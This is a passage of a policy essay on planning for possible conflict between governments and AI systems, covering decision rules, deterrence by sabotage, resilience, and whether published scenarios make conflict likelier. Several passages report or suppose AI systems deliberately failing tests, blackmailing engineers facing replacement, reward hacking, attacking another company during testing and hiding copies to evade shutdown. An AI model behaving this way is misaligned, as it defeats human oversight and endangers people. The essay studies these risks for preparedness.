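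In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats. Loss of control was one of its three scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues cite the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as an example of a government updating its incident-response plans. An incident-response plan for AI would help with a break-in or a faulty system, but a war would also require decisions about armed force and a settlement. Any of these governments may have classified plans that go further.

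Some American states have instead started by regulating the companies. California has required developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents, including losses of control, since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws depend on an authority that can trace and contain whatever a company reports. Without one, a company could obey the law by reporting that its agents had escaped, but the office receiving the report would have no power to disconnect them.

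## Which policy choices do conflict scenarios support?

Even with a contingency plan for war with AI systems, a government has to choose its peacetime policies without knowing whether a war will come. Planners can test a policy by estimating the country's losses under it in each scenario. No policy is likely to do best in every scenario, so the choice also depends on how the government compares the results.

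### Three policies and three futures

Suppose a government has three options. It can restrict AI agents now, for instance by keeping them out of power grids and ports. It can build emergency capacity, such as trained investigators and backup systems for hospitals. Or it can wait until the danger is clearer. The table gives invented estimates of the total loss from each option in three futures, counting both the cost of the policy and any damage from a conflict.

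| Policy | No conflict | Contained outbreak | Sustained conflict | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI agents now | 4 | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| Build emergency capacity | 2 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that future. In a sustained conflict, waiting loses 100 and restriction loses 30, so waiting has a regret of 70. Restriction is the best policy in both kinds of conflict, so its only regret is the 4 it loses if peace lasts. Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is restriction.

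A government willing to assign probabilities to the three futures can compare expected losses instead. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, waiting has the lowest expected loss at 1.6 (0.02 × 30 + 0.01 × 100), compared with 2.54 for emergency capacity and 4.28 for restriction. If they are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, emergency capacity has the lowest at 3.7, compared with 4.85 for restriction and 5.1 for waiting.

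Each of the three policies is best under one of these calculations, even though they all use the same table of losses. If a contained outbreak is twice as likely as a sustained conflict, waiting has the lowest expected loss when the combined probability of the two is below about 6 per cent, emergency capacity when it is between about 6 and 23 per cent, and restriction when it is higher. No published survey gives a probability for a war between humans and AI, so a minister cannot look up which range the country is in.

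Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities, but this also means that it gives a one-in-a-million future as much influence as a likely one. Its result also depends on which futures the planners include. Suppose they add a foreign cyberattack that AI agents would help to repel, with losses of 25 under restriction, 10 with emergency capacity and 8 after waiting. The maximum regret of restriction rises from 4 to 17, and emergency capacity becomes the best choice. Emergency capacity also becomes the best choice if losses from restriction exceed 10 in a peaceful future, which is quite possible if much of the economy relies on agents.

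The government could also build emergency capacity now and restrict agents only when an agreed signpost appears. If the warning always came in time and there were no false alarms, the losses might be 2, 7 and 32. These are the cost of the capacity plus, in a conflict, the losses under restriction. The maximum regret would be 2. But in June 2026 OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and let the test continue. A government that likewise failed to act on its signpost would have only its emergency capacity.

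### Remedies for each cause of war

The table treats the chance of war as fixed, but some policies might change it. Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause of war he identifies, so planners can ask whether a remedy would have helped in a particular scenario.

#### Measuring what AI systems can do

Two sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. To bring their estimates closer together, Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and wargames that involve AI. He also recommends designing AI systems to weigh evidence much as people do.

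Tests can mislead humans because an AI system may deliberately do badly on them. Suppose an AI side knows that it has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and that war would leave each side worse off by the equivalent of 0.1 of whatever is in dispute. It will not accept a deal that gives it less than 0.5. If it fails a test on purpose and humans conclude that its chance is only 0.3, they will offer at most 0.4, and no deal is possible. The AI side might take that risk because a high score could lead people to shut it down while it was still weak.

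More accurate test results would not always help either. In the fictional six-week war, they would only have confirmed the cabinet's reason for attacking.

#### Capping the growth of AI capabilities

That war better supports Goldstein's second remedy, limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. The cabinet's advisers expected the AI side's chance of winning to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If a reliable cap on capabilities had kept that chance below 0.5, a later settlement could have left the humans with more than the 0.6 they expected from fighting immediately.

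Slowing the AI side's growth in power might help even if it eventually became just as strong. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift in power gives the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or come to terms with its rival.

A cap on AI capabilities would have to bind every advanced developer worldwide, and anyone who secretly ignored it would gain on those who obeyed. If people kept improving their defences while AI capabilities stayed fixed, the balance of power would shift against the AI systems instead, giving them a motive to attack before their chances got worse. A cap meant to prevent preventive war would therefore also need some limit on what humans do while it is in force.

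#### Making AI systems more similar to people

To keep a war limited, both sides need to recognise the same limits. Goldstein suggests clearly separating civilian from military AI systems, giving AI systems physical or even partly biological bodies, and setting aside a territory for them, perhaps in Antarctica. Fighting could then centre on the borders of that territory instead of spreading.

A territory would also give the AI side a base with its own electricity and computers, which humans could not switch off. This would raise the AI side's chance of winning a war, so a measure that limits war could also cause the shift in power that leads to one. The division between civilian and military systems would be easier to accept but hard to verify, since an operator could give a civilian system a military task without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

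Goldstein's other proposals could have the opposite effect. He suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they find it hard to act together. He uses Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty, who can overpower him only if they coordinate. But AI systems that cannot coordinate an attack probably cannot agree to stop at a border either, so a government has to decide whether it prefers opponents that struggle to act together or opponents that can keep an agreement.

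#### Giving AI systems a political role

Democracies almost never go to war with one another, a pattern known as the democratic peace. Goldstein hopes to extend it to AI systems by making them citizens of existing democracies or by founding a democratic AI state. AI citizens would also have some loyalty to their country, which might make them less likely to join a revolt.

Giving AI systems the vote is difficult because software can be copied. If a country has 30 million human voters and a company runs 40 million copies of one AI system, the copies could legally win every election. People would have avoided a war by giving up control peacefully. Giving all copies of a system one shared vote would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how different two copies must be to count as separate citizens.

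The democratic peace is also a pattern among human states, most of which have long-established institutions. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder have argued that countries becoming democratic are unusually prone to war, and a newly founded AI state would have only new institutions.

A narrower legal status might have some of the same benefits. In the hypothetical war with scattered agents, the sabotage begins after hosting companies close accounts that have no human owner. A right to rent servers and a duty to pay for any damage would have prevented that dispute without giving the agents a vote. Goldstein also supports property and contract rights for AI systems.

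### Deterrence by sabotage

Any cap on AI would need some way to stop governments from cheating. The most widely discussed proposal relies on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its training or, in the extreme case, by destroying its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines this threat with controls on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to stay ahead of competitors.

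The argument depends on a forecast of how states will behave. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone, and to use force to stop that rival.

Mazarr, a RAND analyst, doubts that such a threat would be credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. The first country to develop it might also be able to block the attack. Each side would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could easily start a war.

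Mazarr also thinks MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Neither superpower could gain by striking first then, because the other could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. MAIM makes peace depend on a constant readiness to strike first. Mazarr's case is strongest if AI progress is gradual. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change how leaders think, and a government that feared sudden defeat might attack despite the risks he lists.

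#### What if the AI system is the adversary?

Mazarr and Delaney both discuss MAIM mainly as a contest between states. It might also prevent a war with AI, as long as no hostile system exists yet. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include loss of control among the dangers they want to avoid, and a government that expects sabotage may be less willing to start a reckless training run.

Once a hostile system is running, threatening its government is much less useful, because that government may no longer control it. The system itself would give in to a threat only if it expected to be safe afterwards, because a system that expects to be deleted whatever it does has nothing to lose by fighting. Being able to disable a data centre quickly would still help, preferably with the consent of the country where it is located. But there would be no single project to sabotage if the agents were scattered across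 thousands of rented servers.

MAIM could also make it harder to recognise an AI attacker. If Washington and Beijing expect each other to sabotage data centres, each will suspect the other first when one of its own fails. An AI system could then damage one facility and leave the two governments to fight over it, as in the invented attack on several ports. In the scattered-agents scenario, an agreement to compare records before retaliating could have prevented a war between states. Such an agreement would be hard to keep under MAIM, which requires each side to act before its rival's project succeeds.

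### Riding out an AI race

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy responds to the same race by trying to remove the reasons for attacking, rather than by trying to win the race or slow it down. They fear countries will race recklessly if they believe the first to develop AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They therefore recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. A country that can recover from an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rivals have less to gain from attacking it.

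Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI, and make society harder to disrupt. To protect the AI industry, he suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening its facilities and adding spare capacity.

Spreading computing facilities across many sites and hiding some of them are sensible precautions against a foreign government, but they could be dangerous against an AI system that runs in those facilities. Suppose officials have to disconnect every site where a hostile system is running, and each attempt has an independent 95 per cent chance of success. With ten sites, they have about a 60 per cent chance of disconnecting all of them (0.95¹⁰). With 100 sites, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Hidden sites would be worse,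 since the officials might not know where to find them.

A government could reduce the conflict between protecting data centres and being able to shut them down by keeping outsiders out while letting authorised people easily isolate the sites by hand. Thick walls, for example, protect against missiles without preventing the operator from cutting the power. Remote off-switches are riskier because a foreign attacker could also use them.

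Other parts of these strategies would work against either opponent. Mazarr considers accidents in which people lose control of AI, and his list includes protecting infrastructure, improving computer security, recovering from disasters and training people to work when systems fail. Neither strategy covers how a government would negotiate with an AI system, so a planner would have to add that.

### The case for resilience

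Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar recommendation from a very different starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they argue that governments should build resilience, the ability to deal with unexpected developments, rather than base policy on the assumption that AI will try to take over.

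Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero when people learn more. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements were able to settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would probably not resolve the uncertainty because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

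In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the danger from misaligned AI may be zero because organisations do not hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gives it control of a factory. They regard the possibility that a system behaves well during testing and turns hostile later as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a system and use better AI to help detect deception.

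The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this account. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the problem to appear. But the agents harmed another company before OpenAI redesigned anything, and engineers had restarted the tests after an earlier outage. Testing protects people only if the test environment contains the consequences and someone acts on the results.

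#### Why the two sides cannot simply compromise

Narayanan and Kapoor think some measures, such as requiring more openness from developers, help however AI turns out. Others help in one kind of future but do harm in another. Limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies might contain a superintelligent system, but it would concentrate wealth and power and leave more people dependent on those companies. Making AI widely available would help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it could release a superintelligent system that nobody can control. A compromise between the two policies might be poor at both containment and defense.

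They also reject choosing a policy by weighting each outcome by its estimated probability, because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. In the worked example, the best policy changed from waiting to emergency capacity when the chance of some conflict rose from 3 to 10 per cent, and experts could easily disagree by more than that.

Their alternative is to defend the places where an attack would do damage. To stop fraudulent emails, for instance, they would rely on filters, safer browsers and staff training, since a request to an AI model for a persuasive email can look the same whether the purpose is marketing or theft. They argue that the same defences would work against a misaligned system, and that defenders need capable AI too. Google, for example, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software before attackers do.

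Narayanan's advice to policymakers, in a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." These two goals can conflict. Diffusion means more people and organisations use AI, so more ports, hospitals and power companies could come to depend on the same systems. If those systems turned hostile, a government would face the problem of the hidden port attack on a much larger scale. Manual backups would reduce the danger, but companies often adopt AI to stop paying the staff who would operate those backups.

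#### Resilience without a catastrophe

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for resilience that doesn't depend on a war. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety equipment is. AI agents make such systems faster and less predictable. Jackson cites a survey of companies using AI in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

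Jackson argues that a country should aim for the largest net benefit from AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to incidents, while another starts two years later, also gains 100 a year and loses only 10. The late starter nets 90 a year to the leader's 60, so its total catches up six years after the leader began (90 × 4 = 60 × 6).

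One scenario study examines four futures between extreme abundance and human extinction, and concludes that resilience matters more as AI incidents become more severe and spread more easily. This conclusion partly reflects the study's design, which assumes large benefits in all four futures and varies only the type and scale of the risks. The scenarios are better evidence that resilience is worth having in many futures than of how much a government should spend on it.

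### Preparing before the evidence arrives

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group rejects the idea that governments can give a risk low priority once they have labeled it speculative, or put off dealing with a danger until it is more immediate. It expects AI systems to begin improving themselves in a rapid loop within two to ten years.

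Much of the disagreement concerns how quickly people will trust AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect such failures to keep adoption slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. It is even more concerned about AI laboratories, which are lightly regulated and can use a new model in their own research as soon as it exists.

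The doctors could still overrule bad advice, so the figure shows that people will consult AI quickly, not that they will let it act alone. The point about laboratories is harder to answer. A laboratory can use a system to help build its successor without permission from a hospital or a power company, and the testing that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have to take place there.

The asteroid example also fits AI imperfectly. Astronomers could expect an answer years before 2032, in time to plan a response, but nobody knows whether research will settle the question of catastrophic misalignment before a dangerous system exists. If a government needs three years to train inspectors, and clear evidence of danger would arrive only one year before a conflict, it has to start training them two years before that evidence arrives.

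Other work on emergencies also supports preparing before a crisis. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and says the impossible cases require immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. The players in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues also wanted capabilities and a response plan in place before the crisis. This work doesn't establish how much a government should spend, because the same reasoning would apply to any imaginable disaster. Governments should start earlier on measures that take years to build if those measures are cheap or useful for other purposes, but they need better evidence before funding expensive ones that help only against a hostile AI system.

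#### Measures that both sides support

On this reading, the two sides disagree less about whether to prepare than about which preparations are worth their cost if AI never turns hostile. Resilience is itself a preparation for events that have not happened. In November 2025 members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. According to a summary of Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, they agreed that developers have not solved alignment and that safety cannot depend on training models alone. They supported five measures:

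- keeping AI systems from controlling critical systems on their own;
- requiring developers to be open about their work;
- having independent auditors check it;
- building governments' capacity to track AI;
- preventing AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring.

These measures would have helped in several of the scenarios. An AI system would have had more trouble crippling several ports in one night if it could not run a port alone. If officials had tracked AI agents, they could have traced the sabotage by scattered agents sooner. In the six-week war, monitoring might have shown the company earlier that its system was altering its successor.

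The list also overlaps with two of Goldstein's remedies, although the teams did not arrive at it by studying the causes of war. Auditors could measure what AI systems can do, and monitoring would restrain self-improvement. But monitoring is much weaker than a cap, because people who watch a system grow stronger could still have a motive to attack it. The list does not include giving AI systems territory or a vote.

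A government could adopt all five without deciding who is right about superintelligence. It would still have to decide whether to let developers release their most powerful models for anyone to download, and the agreement is little help there. Narayanan and Kapoor see open models as a source of resilience, while a planner who expects a hostile system would see them as copies that no government could recall.

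## Could planning for conflict make it more likely?

Planning for a war with AI systems requires describing one, and both the descriptions and the preparations could make conflict more likely. AI systems trained on the descriptions might become more hostile. An AI system or a foreign government might mistake the preparations for the start of an attack. Attackers might find useful details in a published scenario, and officials who have rehearsed a war might interpret an accident as the start of one.

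### Learning hostility from text

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet (pretraining), and then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. The internet has many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people and seize power, and any war scenario published online adds to them.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner warned that training a model to predict an essay saying that powerful AI will probably have bad goals may make the model more likely to adopt bad goals. Some readers objected that a very capable system would work out how to deceive people without reading about it. Turner replied that he was worried about whether such text makes a system more inclined to deceive, not whether it teaches the system that deception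 exists.

Anthropic has found some evidence that models can pick up a behaviour from documents that describe it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained pretrained models on invented documents about Claude, the company's assistant. The documents stated that Claude often gets high scores by defeating the purpose of a task, but included no examples. In the largest of a series of models, this behaviour rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent of responses. Documents stating that Claude never does this lowered it to 3.5 per cent. One smaller model showed no increase, and realistic training as an assistant removed most of the harm. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary.

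In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test that trained models from scratch. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The versions differed in what their training text contained about AI. The team then gave each version thousands of situations and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as resisting shutdown. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

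| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

*Alignment Pretraining* found that documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on a model's behavior in the situations they covered and no effect in other situations, while documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect in both. After training as an assistant, the model given extra documents about misaligned AI did slightly better than the ordinary one, although some of the harm lasted when the team added such documents only late in pretraining. An earlier abstract of the paper also reports that later training for harmless purposes weakened the benefits of assistant training.

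In tests before its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that they might replace it. Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). In the company's more cautious technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. They reduced blackmail in tests from 65 to 19 per cent by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AI behaving well. This is good evidence that such documents help, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because the team did not train a comparable model without science fiction in its training data.

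#### What this means for published scenarios

None of these experiments measured the effect of publishing a war scenario. Tice and colleagues based one test question on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI system designs its successor, but they did not test how training on *AI 2027* affects a model. They also added far more text than planners could write. The 5 billion tokens about misaligned AI that they added during the main stage of pretraining equal about 125,000 scenarios of 30,000 words (about 40,000 tokens) each.

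Much less text can affect a model's behaviour if it comes late in training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character begins giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. The researchers also found that characters who resembled the assistant influenced models more. A scenario about a polite, useful system that turns on its operators might therefore have more influence than *The Terminator*, though nobody has tested this. But a published scenario would normally enter training much earlier, among trillions of other tokens.

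Later training can also override what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one on 190 million tokens about a charter for fair trading, and it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when doing so conflicted with profit. When they changed 2 per cent of the examples in the final stage of training to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. Later training might override hostile ideas just as easily, but it might do the same to the stories about well-behaved AI that developers hope will protect people.

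In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself calls self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical". He wants developers to change how they train AI, but he does not want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions. He doubts self-censorship would make a difference among so much other text. A reader of his essay added that if ordinary writing can make AI dangerous, people have to discuss the danger to stop developers from training on that writing. Planners can ask websites to block automated collection of their scenarios, but some collectors will ignore the request. Developers are better placed to act, since they can leave scenarios out of the training data or add more documents about AI behaving well.

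### Preparations that look like an attack

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two sides that both want peace can still end up fighting. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and the first state takes this as evidence that it was right to be afraid. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Unlike preventive war, this kind of conflict can start without either side expecting a shift in power.

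Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid and wants to keep operating. The government, worried about blackouts, gives every hospital a generator and trains staff to run the grid by hand. The government intends these as defences, but they also remove its main reason to keep the system on. The system might conclude that a shutdown is coming and hide copies of itself abroad. Officials who found the copies would probably see them as proof of hostility. During the Cold War, critics of fallout shelters similarly argued that a government able to protect its people might be more willing to start a nuclear war.

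*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models confrontation between humans and an AGI as a game. People either trust the AGI or act against it first, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would gain by fighting people who trust it, conflict is the only stable outcome. If it would not, peace and conflict are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by attacking, no matter what it expects the other to do.

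An example with invented payoffs shows how preparations could make attacking more or less attractive. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 3 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 7 and its victim gets 0. A side does better to hold back as long as it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50 per cent. If it protects its equipment well enough to keep 2 after a surprise attack, it does better to hold back until that chance reaches 75 per cent. If it instead builds a weapon that raises its gain from a surprise attack from 7 to 9, it does better to attack once the chance exceeds 25 per cent.

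Even resilience is not always reassuring. The hospital generators limit the damage from an attack, but they also reduce the harm that ordering a shutdown would cause. The table compares four measures by how they could be used in a first strike.

| Measure | How it could help people strike first | What could make it less threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Generators and manual controls | They make a shutdown cheaper for people | A published rule on when officials may order a shutdown |
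| Limits on what an AI system can access | They leave it with fewer ways to respond | The same limits for every system, set before anyone uses it |
| Remote off-switch | It can stop a peaceful system as easily as a hostile one | A requirement that a court and a ministry both agree |
| AI built to hunt other AI systems | It can attack without warning | Restrictions on where it runs, though outsiders could hardly check them |

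Limits on what an AI system can access are probably the easiest measure to recognise as defensive, because a system that has never controlled a power grid loses nothing when it is denied control of one. A system for hunting hostile AI copies is the hardest to recognise as defensive, because preparing to destroy peaceful copies would look much the same.

All this assumes an AI system that follows what governments are doing and wants to survive. There is little evidence about how current systems would react to such preparations. The blackmail tests show that the prospect of replacement can provoke hostile behaviour, but they tested an individual system in fictional situations, not a political dispute.

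Other governments could misread the same preparations. To the Chinese government, an American plan to disable data centres worldwide during an AI revolt would look much like a plan to disable China's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses the security dilemma between states and warns that leaders may rely too heavily on AI advice in a crisis. An AI adviser could miss something that people would grasp intuitively, or be manipulated by an adversary. If both governments used such advisers, one might mistake the other's harmless exercise for a threat before anyone had asked about it.

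### Detail that helps an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the harm that can come from spreading true information. A war scenario might reveal a weakness that an attacker, human or AI, had not noticed, or combine scattered facts into a usable plan.

Open publication gives a scenario the most scrutiny. The Existential Risk Observatory, for example, could object to RAND's choice of routes to extinction because RAND had published its analysis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* defends publishing its own work by arguing that its scenarios come from public sources, that it describes government functions rather than ways to attack, and that an adversary could infer the gaps in preparedness anyway. It adds that allies can easily share such scenarios because they contain no secret intelligence. The argument that an adversary could infer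 the gaps is more convincing for a foreign intelligence service than for a small group, which might lack the time or skill to find them.

Restricted circulation keeps details from some attackers but also from people who could correct mistakes. America's first general nuclear war plan was secret, so the public could not object to how few choices it left the president. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, an essay prompted by the Anthropic experiment, points out that secrecy shuts out researchers who do not work for major organisations. It recommends keeping most discussion public but discussing a threat privately if it is new, hard to think of or especially horrific. The essay is mainly about what AI systems might learn in training, but its criteria also make sense for human attackers. Against an AI opponent, restricted circulation works only if it cannot reach the computers that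 hold the documents.

A planner can also publish the scenario without its operational detail. A minister deciding whether to buy generators needs to know that an attack could cut off a region's power for two weeks, but not which equipment the attackers would damage. Without that detail, however, an engineer reading the public version cannot tell whether a two-week blackout is realistic. Independent engineers could examine the full version and publish their overall judgement. Readers would have to trust these engineers, so the planners should not be the only people choosing them.

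Contingency plans need more protection than scenarios, since they may contain the locations of backup control rooms and the names of people with emergency powers. But keeping everything secret would worsen the security dilemma, because outsiders couldn't see that a government meant its preparations as defences. The government could publish the conditions under which it would order a shutdown and keep the locations secret.

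### Seeing a war in an accident

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how a political issue becomes a security issue, a process it calls securitisation. Someone in authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of a state or another valued group, and asks for measures that normal rules forbid. If the audience accepts this, emergency action can replace ordinary debate. This can happen whether or not the threat is real. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about drawbacks and alternatives.

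Computer security offers an early example. The American directive that followed *WarGames* gave an intelligence agency authority over some civilian computers, and Congress later took much of it away. The computers were vulnerable, but that did not settle whether an intelligence agency should be in charge of protecting them.

The clearest examples in AI policy concern rivalry with China. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, that the United States had to reach superintelligence first and that its national security agencies would end up running the project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. An online discussion, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, suggests that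 the essays may have encouraged the race they described. That is plausible, but the commission already had reasons to worry about China, and the fact that its recommendation followed the essays does not show that they influenced it. Neither case involved fear of a war with AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence that scenarios of such a war would make one more likely.

How officials classify an incident affects who takes charge. Suppose a port's cranes stop working. If officials treat it as a software fault, engineers look for the cause and share what they find. If they treat it as a crime, the police collect evidence for a court. If they treat it as an act of war, the armed forces may keep the evidence secret and act on suspicion. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company published an account within days, and OpenAI matched the attack to its own records soon afterwards.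 Military secrecy might have delayed that discovery while governments suspected one another.

Too mild a label can also be dangerous. A government that treated every attack by AI agents as an ordinary crime could miss the start of a war, much as American aviation analysts dismissed suicide hijackings because they expected hijackers to bargain. Officials could reduce both risks by agreeing beforehand what evidence would justify each label, and by having police and engineers respond first while the evidence is unclear. In the meantime, they could still take urgent protective steps, such as isolating a damaged network, without declaring war.

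### Safeguards for scenario authors

At least one scenario in every set should end peacefully and explain why. In the power-grid example, the AI system might accept inspections in return for a guarantee against deletion, or engineers might discover that the copies abroad were ordinary backups. These endings let officials rehearse something other than fighting. They may also make better training text. Tice and colleagues used documents about well-behaved AI, many of which describe a system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A single scenario would hardly change a model, but scenario writers lose nothing by including such a choice.

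Authors should also say what they are uncertain about and how uncertain they are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing tests, found only weak support for the plausibility of loss of control. It states that this reflects the immaturity of the tests and is not a finding that the risk is low. A scenario author could be equally specific by saying, for example, that experiments have shown AI systems resisting replacement but that the three-month war in the story is invented. Such statements belong in the story itself as well as the preface, because people often quote scenarios in extracts.

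Every set of scenarios should also include a false alarm. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) lists faulty warnings of an imminent attack among the ways automated systems could cause unintended escalation. If real attacks are rare, even a very accurate alarm will usually produce more false warnings than real ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious computer failures, and a hostile AI system causes one of them. An alarm that detects 99 per cent of hostile attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other failures will probably flag the real attack and about ten other failures, so only about one alarm in 11 would be genuine. Players should have to choose their first response before learning whether the alarm is real, and then deal with the consequences if they are wrong.

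Authors should consider who would gain from the way their scenario describes the problem. A defence ministry may get a larger budget if people expect a war, and a company that sells AI defences may find new customers. An AI developer may prefer to call the same event an accident, because a loss of control could bring stricter regulation. These interests don't make a description false, but authors can disclose who paid for the scenario and ask people who would lose from its recommendations to review it before publication. If a scenario recommends emergency powers, the reviewers could include a civil liberties lawyer and the operators of data centres that the government would seize.
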